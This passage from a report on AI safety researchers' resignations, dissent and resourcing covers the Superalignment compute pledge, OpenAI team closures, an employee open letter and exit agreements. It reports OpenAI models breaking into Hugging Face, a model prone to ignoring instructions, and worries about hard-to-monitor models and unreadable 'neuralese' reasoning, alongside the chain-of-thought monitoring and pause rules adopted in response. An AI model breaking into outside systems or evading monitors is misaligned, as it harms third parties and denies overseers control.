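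The statements are also written to persuade. Leike and Coxon ended with appeals to colleagues, Turner argues that pledge-signers who stay should explain themselves or quit, and Robinson wants governments and others outside the companies to create stronger incentives for safety. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but insisted that the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech mentions accusations that some public resignations are part of a coordinated effort to spread distrust of AI and encourage government intervention. The people accused have denied this. Even if some leavers coordinated, their claims about their employers could still be true. It is harder to guess how wanting to persuade affects what they write about themselves. A writer who wants sympathy may dwell on suffering. The seven mostly left it out, and a writer who wants to influence policy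 has a reason to do so, because critics could otherwise dismiss the argument as coming from a troubled mind.

Contracts also limit what former employees can say. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement but still could not say everything, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired continued to apply. Such terms are most likely to cover budgets, computing allocations and unreleased models, the details readers would need to judge whether a company underinvested. This may partly explain why public complaints are so often about culture and priorities, which former employees can discuss without revealing figures.

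The timing of these statements is also a problem, which more honesty or looser contracts would not fix. Coxon posted on the day he resigned, and Robinson published within about a week. Moral injury is by definition lasting, so a statement written that early could not establish it. It could also miss harm that becomes apparent only after the relief of leaving has passed. Turner wrote longer after leaving, which may be one reason he says more about how it felt.

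Some people who resigned said they left on good terms. Sutskever, who had led the same safety team as Leike, announced his departure a couple of days before Leike did. Goldman and Kahn report that his farewell post expressed confidence that the company would develop artificial general intelligence safely and to people's benefit. Leike gave the opposite account of the company's prospects that same week, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference was in what the two men believed and how much was in what they chose to publish. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 over its deal with the Pentagon, objected on principle but still wrote of her "deep respect for Sam and the team", according to Gizmodo. Counting only angry departures would miss objections like hers, because a warm farewell doesn't mean the person was content.

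## What people who stay have said

Some employees who share Coxon's view of the danger have said so publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon on X within an hour and a half of the resignation, judging by the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. He added that current models are not an extinction threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

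Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan also reports Marks's view that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

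*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together.

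In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". *I Agree With Jacob*, a technology blog post (paddo, 2026), discusses this statement alongside an essay that Dario Amodei published a day before he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In the essay, Amodei called for pacing AI development but said this did not mean halting training. Nolan reports another defence from executives at both companies, who say that safety and capability do not inherently conflict because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better too.

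None of these employees accused Anthropic or OpenAI of underinvesting in safety. Hubinger complains that nobody has the necessary science, and a bigger budget might not produce it soon. His figure is less unusual than the reaction suggested. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of advanced AI. A person can hold that view and still think their employer spends generously on safety, so these posts are good evidence that the employees are afraid but poor evidence that they feel betrayed.

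### Three researchers at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang also posted that September, while they worked at OpenAI. The company later dismissed them, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, The Standard reports. He also endorsed a proposal that AI companies avoid "neuralese", model reasoning in a form people cannot read. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself.

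In a post about the company on 11 September, Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. He named no decision, so the post doesn't show whether he thought OpenAI gave safety too few people or chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, describes him as one of the company's louder voices of concern about how hard its Astra model was to monitor, which suggests this was one of the things he was unhappy about. Employees who can openly disagree with their company are spared the part of moral distress that comes from having to hide what they think, though they may still be unable to change anything.

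### The July letter

Employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) six weeks before Coxon resigned and a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the American government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave two reasons: AI companies may soon automate their own research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

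*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the letter, which does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause." He said they wanted the option of one, with support from a third party if the time came.

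The number of signatories reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), and Jasmine Wang later gave it as 1,386. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, also signed.

Anthropic supported the letter outright. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Zvi Mowshowitz gives both replies in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google offered only a general commitment to developing AI "safely and securely". Meta declined to comment.

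Signing a letter that one's own chief executive has signed is hardly dissent. Because the letter attributes the problem to competition between companies, employees could sign it in good conscience whether they thought their company gave its safety teams too few resources or did everything it should. The signatures are therefore little evidence of how many people are unhappy with their employers. Some of the personal comments come closer to dissent. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development, though even he blamed international competition for the shrinking margins for error.

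### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Hirschman saw loyalty mainly as an attachment that makes people put off leaving and gives them a reason to speak up first. Other writers often treat it as a third response, which means staying and trusting that things will improve.

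Coxon's resignation was an exit. The posts by Marks, Balesni and Jasmine Wang were voice, though they were speaking to the public at least as much as to their managers. Korbak's remark combined voice with some loyalty. So did Hubinger's post, in which he defended Anthropic's effort but also said the company had no plan. The July letter was voice with the employer's approval. The scheme doesn't fully describe Leike's case, because he left OpenAI in protest but stayed in the AI race by joining a competitor.

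Hirschman also described a trap that closely fits this workforce. Leaving an organisation that endangers everybody does not remove the danger to the person who leaves, whereas a customer can get rid of a bad product by no longer buying it. Members may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they grow more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. They could be right, but the same conviction could also keep them there whatever the company did.

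### The case for staying

The argument starts from the claim that a less careful company would lead if this one held back. Outside experts told Nolan in July that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found AI leaders converging on the same view. Nobody has measured how much more careful the employer is than its nearest rival, or how much its presence speeds the others up, and the argument depends on both. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) argues that founding a "safety-first" competitor shortened the time left to prepare, though its author concedes that it is not a balanced analysis. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can also all reason this way, although at most one of the three companies can be the most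 careful.

Even if the claim is true, it justifies the company's existence, not any particular person's job there. The next step in the argument is that some safety work needs access to the best models, because dangerous behaviour may appear first in the most capable systems, and outsiders may not see those until release, if ever. This is plausible for testing and monitoring. It is weaker for research that people can do on older or openly available models, and no public estimate shows how safety work divides between the two. Outside access also depends on company policy, and giving auditors more access would weaken this reason for taking a job inside. In their parting letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and the company said it strongly agreed.

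Last, a departure removes a dissenting voice. Hirschman thought the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses some of its most useful critics. A reader commenting on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) made a similar case. The reader wrote that a replacement would probably be less skilled and less motivated by safety. Beliefs within an organisation also tend to converge, the reader argued, so it helps to have someone there saying persuasively that the technology could kill everyone. The reader even favoured taking jobs that make models more capable, partly because managers can more easily dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety.

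Coxon's case complicates this step, because his exit prompted much of the speaking out that followed. Hubinger, Marks and Anna Wang were all responding to him. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, but a person deciding whether to leave could not count on an audience that large. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's, and suggests that public opposition to data centres had made the audience readier to listen by September. Nobody can settle whether dissenters do more good inside or outside without knowing which company decisions would have gone differently without them, and no company has published that.

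### The case against

Remmelt Ellen, whose post prompted the reader's reply, believes that safety researchers do harm on balance by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One reason he gives is that they make the company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He also points out that managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for, and that alignment techniques can help the company grow by making its products more useful.

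80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replied that such jobs, even those outside safety teams, could be the best step for some of its readers. But its own guidance urged people to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Who is right depends partly on whether recruits, politicians and customers would trust a company less if its well-known safety researchers left. One could study this, at least for recruits, by asking people who accepted or refused jobs. Without such evidence, the credibility argument, like the argument about careful companies, rests on a guess about what other people would do.

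Pay and colleagues may also affect a person's judgement. Ellen argued that working long hours among people who earn what you earn makes it hard to keep perspective. Shares add to the pressure. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing one at more than $1 trillion. Someone asking that month whether their employer was too reckless to work for could have had a lot of money at stake.

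Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity to the ground "for a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". He expected that many colleagues would do the same, and insisted that they were scared and not marketing anything. Zeteo's writers asked whether they would still do so after the company went public. His offer is hard to test because nobody can exchange shares for a lower risk of extinction. It is also hard to test whether money affects people's judgement, since those it has swayed may sincerely believe that it hasn't. Employees can live on far less than they earn, keep close friends outside the company and write down in advance what would make them resign, but nobody has shown that these precautions work.

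The remaining objection is that people overestimate their influence. Most people who join a company to change it expect to affect their colleagues more than their colleagues affect them, and they cannot all be right. Hirschman noticed a related problem among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from within the government. Superiors could treat an official as the resident doubter, listen politely, and discount in advance whatever he said. Turner's months of unanswered proposals at Google DeepMind seem to support this objection, but he also persuaded, or helped persuade, Jeff Dean to sign a legal brief. Isolated cases like his cannot show how much influence a typical safety researcher has.

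### How these beliefs might affect guilt

No study has examined how either position affects guilt among safety staff, so any account of the effects is inference. In the 2009 model by Litz and colleagues, people recover more easily when they blame particular circumstances than when they blame their own character. An employee who helped with a release they thought hasty could therefore feel less guilty if they explain it by circumstances, as in "We are in a race that nobody can leave alone."

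The same belief could make guilt worse. An employee who stays because the outcome may depend on people like them takes on a very large responsibility, so each lost argument looks like a personal failure. Resigning might not relieve the guilt. People in the model also find it easiest to forgive themselves for giving in to temporary pressure, but the race has no obvious end.

Employees who come to believe that they have little influence can reasonably blame themselves less for what the company does, but they lose their main justification for staying. If they also believe that their presence reassures the public, staying becomes a transgression they repeat every working day. Someone who leaves with this belief might feel relief, or regret the years spent there. Speaking out could ease the guilt of those who feel complicit, or worsen it by making them state publicly how dangerous they think their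 work is. Thomas described fear, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Neither they nor Hubinger, Marks, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang described guilt or moral injury in these posts.

### The employees who said nothing

Most employees neither posted nor signed. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn staff counts from the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit, or about 4% of the three workforces together. Mowshowitz, who reproduces these figures, thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Jasmine Wang later guessed that 8–10% of all frontier company staff had signed. That would imply a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, but Trask counted more than 26,000 people at just three companies, so she was either counting a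 narrower group or guessing too high.

Neither figure gives the share of safety staff who signed. The LinkedIn counts presumably include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, many of whom may never have seen the letter. Others may have thought the risk small, disliked involving the American government, considered petitions useless, or worried about a visa or a promotion. The figures also don't distinguish non-signers who were content from those too distressed to discuss work.

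Private concern may be more widespread. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked". But these people had agreed to talk to reporters, so they are a selected group too. Mowshowitz called the burst of posts in September a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once others have gone first. Lichtenberg warns that a cascade can also make agreement appear far larger than it is, because each new statement makes the next one easier to believe and repeat.

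Employees' silence since October is even harder to interpret. OpenAI told its staff that the three dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Employees who doubt this have a new reason to keep quiet, whether or not the doubt is justified, while those who believe it may have had nothing to say anyway.

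## Records of how companies resourced and reorganised safety teams

Some complaints about underinvestment are factual claims, and a few can be checked against company documents, press investigations and court testimony. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, so it can't show whether safety staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind have similar grounds for complaint.

### The Superalignment pledge

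The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced the team on 5 July 2023 and set a four-year deadline for working out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of computing power.

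OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike tweeted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". His tweet omits "we've secured to date", which limits the promise to what OpenAI had obtained or contracted for by July 2023. If OpenAI kept buying chips, it could keep the promise while giving the effort a shrinking share of its total computing power.

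OpenAI also pledged the chips to work on a problem, not strictly to a team. It called Superalignment its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so chips those teams used for the same problem could arguably count towards the pledge. Chips used for routine work on making ChatGPT safe presumably could not, because OpenAI described that work as additional.

### What 20% could have meant

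According to one person interviewed in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings give very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and that its total doubled every year, to 200, 400 and then 800. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, the work would get 20 units a year, which is 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. If the promise was a one-off amount equal to a single year's use of those chips, spread evenly over the four years, the work would get 5 units a year, which is 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

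| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of OpenAI's whole total, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, kept for four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| A one-off amount, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| A one-off amount, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

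The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total in each year, and the last row assumes 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Under the most generous reading, OpenAI would provide fifteen times as much computing power over the whole period as under the least generous. The wording rules out the top row, because a share of what the company had secured "to date" doesn't grow with later purchases. It leaves open which of the other three readings OpenAI meant.

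About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 stock of chips. If OpenAI had promised the team that full share from the start, it broke the promise within a year. But if the team was due only 5% or 1% by then, it could have received far less than 20% and still been on schedule. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

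### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI reset its teams' computing budgets every quarter. Between resets, researchers with a new project could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests, even though its regular budget was already far below the promised level. They said that Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

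The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five supported Leike's complaint about it and said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the dispute over Altman can't be the main cause, and OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge.

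Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them, ten months into the four-year programme.

In the reply to Leike described earlier, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they needed to "keep elevating our safety work" as models became more powerful. Kahn reads their post as calling for much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. They did not mention the 20% promise. A company could sincerely change its mind about which kind of safety research is more useful, and that would be a respectable reason to move chips elsewhere, but it would not explain why OpenAI never told the team what the promise meant.

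In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) did not think the team had simply become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to other prestigious work at OpenAI. The company had described its own technology as a threat to humanity ten months earlier, and he argued that disbanding the team working on that threat was irresponsible, whatever OpenAI had learned since. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional. This overlooks the possibility that the two sides agreed about the danger but disagreed about method or organisation. Holmes took that possibility more seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. OpenAI had said it was folding the researchers into its wider research arm, where they would be less cloistered, though Holmes granted that critics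 had good reason to be sceptical.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both, and they may well have sympathised with the team. They also didn't compare its treatment with that of other groups. Chips were scarce, and if managers refused most flex requests from everyone, Superalignment's refusals are weaker evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. Still, several people gave matching accounts of a specific process, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them. The complaint that the team got much less than the 20% figure suggested is therefore well supported. Whether OpenAI broke its word depends on the meaning of a sentence that it never clarified. That question might not matter much to a researcher who took the job because of the "20%" and didn't get the chips.

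### Closures and mergers since 2024

OpenAI has since closed or rearranged several other groups with safety duties:

- In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, said as he left that its staff would be "distributed among other teams", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- By April 2025 the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, had quietly moved to healthcare work. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that OpenAI had put all safety governance under one committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's leadership rotates yearly, which the spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.
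- In early 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became "chief futurist".
- In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.
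- At the end of the same month, according to the Financial Times, it disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denies this.

On Preparedness, the newspaper reported that senior people in existing teams had taken over separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe the same division of work and differ only over whether it still amounts to a team. If several teams already shared the work in April 2025, as OpenAI said then, there may have been little left to disband.

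Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* gives the company's reason as streamlining before its stock market listing, after Altman asked employees to spend less time on "side quests". Engadget also calls the changes staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The timing alarmed critics because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. The earlier merger under Glaese can't have been a response to that incident, since Chen announced it before OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own models.

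A team's name can also give the wrong idea of its work. Mission Alignment's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone. It was not set up to do technical research on controlling AI, so closing it probably reduced that research very little. Superalignment was larger, and OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the company's chips.

None of these changes proves that safety work had fewer staff or less computing power afterwards. There is a reasonable case for mergers, since safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can raise a problem while it is still simple to fix, and a separate team may be easy to ignore. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can argue for it, and Kahn's account of Superalignment after Sutskever's withdrawal suggests how much that can matter. An executive responsible for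 both research and safety may also settle conflicts between them privately, whereas a separate head of safety could take them to the chief executive. Determining which effect was stronger at OpenAI would require staffing and computing figures from before and after each change.

Frequent reorganisation could strain staff even if resources held steady. For example, a researcher promised six weeks for a set of tests may find, two reorganisations later, that the manager who made the promise is no longer in charge. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that some employees saw OpenAI's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, though the reshuffles went well beyond safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams aligning the company's most powerful models were still going through a messy reorganisation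 in August.

### Testing time and safety rules

OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to Fortune's sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson said that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe them as reduced testing. The spokesperson referred Obsolete to the company's updated safety policy and did not say how long the tests took.

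The number of days spent testing is a crude measure. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a week, and a small update to an existing model needs less scrutiny than a new one. But testers who find something odd still need time to work out whether it is dangerous, and developers need time to fix it. Moral distress depends most on whether the testers thought they had finished, and no public record of either episode establishes that.

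Two OpenAI releases raised a related complaint about safety reports, in which a company describes its tests and their results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete notes that the company had released its Deep Research tool that winter, weeks before publishing the safety report, which classed the tool as a frontier model. Exempting other models would be a sensible rule if OpenAI consistently published reports when it released frontier models.

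OpenAI also published a second version of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on risky releases, in April 2025, shortly after Obsolete had contacted the company for comment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased to see an update, but objected that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a model might do if someone deliberately made it better at causing harm. A company may have good reasons to drop a costly test, but staff who had relied on the promise could see its removal as a breach, particularly if nobody explained it to them.

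### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, so their statements carry more weight than anonymous remarks to reporters. But the trial covered safety resources only in passing. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

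Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her team, AGI Readiness. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined in 2021, and that people there commonly talked about safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". She also testified that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review such launches, had evaluated it.

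Her account of the culture agrees with Leike's complaint about "shiny products", though two people from neighbouring teams aren't a representative sample of the company. The Bing launch is more useful evidence because it is a specific event in which somebody bypassed a rule. It also shows a limit on what OpenAI's safety staff could control, since Microsoft made the release.

In May, Altman rejected the accusation that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that it could not have raised enough money without a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict concerned Musk's legal claims and does not settle whether OpenAI gave its safety teams enough resources. No witness appears to have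 testified about the share of computing power those teams received.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

The strongest evidence against the complaint that employers underinvest in safety is that OpenAI has stopped profitable work for the sake of safety. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 26 August 2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. During the pause, the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August while researchers did smaller tests. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

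It also put more computing power into monitoring its models' chains of thought, and made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives them the power to stop work, the resource that safety teams have most often seemed to lack.

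These steps suggest that OpenAI sometimes gives up speed for safety, though it may still have done too little before July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that critics suspected the models behind the break-in had already reached a level of risk at which the company's own policy required a temporary halt. In its August account, OpenAI admitted that it already had chain-of-thought monitors but had not been running them on the evaluations in question. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, about six weeks earlier, and OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner. Its new procedures are meant to make clear who must escalate a warning and who can stop a run, which more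 money alone would not have done.

This account comes from OpenAI, which did not say how many people or chips it had moved or whether the reassigned staff would stay in safety work once training resumed. A temporary transfer during a crisis doesn't address complaints about ordinary budgets, though it could lead to a larger transfer.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit. The Standard reports that the company found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. These are safety problems, but they would also annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. It also had another model to launch that week, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. Cancelling a model that would have pleased customers and worried only the safety staff would be stronger evidence.

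The August measures also show that much safety work happens outside teams with safety in their names. Security engineers built stronger isolation for experiments, and OpenAI expanded the automated graders that reward models for stopping when a task is impossible or broken. Counting only the closures of dedicated safety teams would miss this work and could make safety work appear to be shrinking when it was growing.

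### The missing figures

No frontier AI company appears to publish the share of its spending or computing power that goes to safety. Even an honest company would have trouble producing a single figure, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The safety share would look large if the company counted all such training, but could be tiny if it counted only research on controlling future systems, such as Superalignment's. The share can also fall while support for safety holds steady or rises. If a company doubles its total number of chips and the safety share drops from 20% to 10%, safety researchers have as many chips as before.

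Employees may not see the whole budget either, even if they know what their own team was refused. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were very siloed, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Executives can see the totals, but they have an interest in describing them favourably. An employee whose team lacks resources can therefore wrongly conclude that the whole company neglects safety, and someone on a well-funded team can wrongly assume that the other teams are well funded too.

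A company could publish how many chips each safety team requested and received, along with the refusal rate for other research teams. It could also publish the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, and list each time safety staff asked for a delay and what happened. These figures would give staff and managers the same facts to argue about, though they wouldn't settle how much investment in safety is enough. Until companies publish them, outsiders can judge a complaint about a particular promise, such as Superalignment's 20%, far better than a complaint that a whole company spends too little.

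A government investigation could obtain such records without the companies' cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened a broad inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Standard. The inquiry's scope is unclear, and the agency may never publish what it finds.

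## Records of what staff could say and what it cost them

Safety staff know some figures companies do not publish, such as how long a test took or how many chips managers refused to give their team. Their contracts generally forbid sharing these figures outside the company.

Limits on speech can add to strain fairly directly. When an employer stops a person from acting on a danger, the next best thing is often to tell someone else, such as a regulator or a friend in the same field, who might act on it or explain why it is smaller than it looks. An employee who has to keep quiet can't pass the problem on or find out that they were wrong. If a contract makes silence a condition of keeping money, anyone who signs it has agreed to the silence and may later blame themselves for that. Nobody has measured these effects at AI companies. The available records cover the rules themselves and a handful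 of people who came into conflict with them, nearly all at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported, in a passage that Willison reproduced, that the clause applied for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

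Departing OpenAI staff stood to lose pay for work they had already done if they refused to promise silence. Companies often offer extra money for such a promise instead, so someone who refuses is no worse off than before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost trust in the company's leaders, refused to sign the agreement. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He was free to explain his refusal, but people who had signed could not even mention the agreement. Piper published its terms the week Jan Leike resigned.

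Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman's reply on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision allowing it, called this genuinely embarrassing, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then reported on company documents that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. This does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign papers they haven't read closely.

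OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from one-sided non-disparagement terms, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign seems to have cost him nothing in the end. Altman said the company had never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but someone deciding whether to sign had no way of knowing that.

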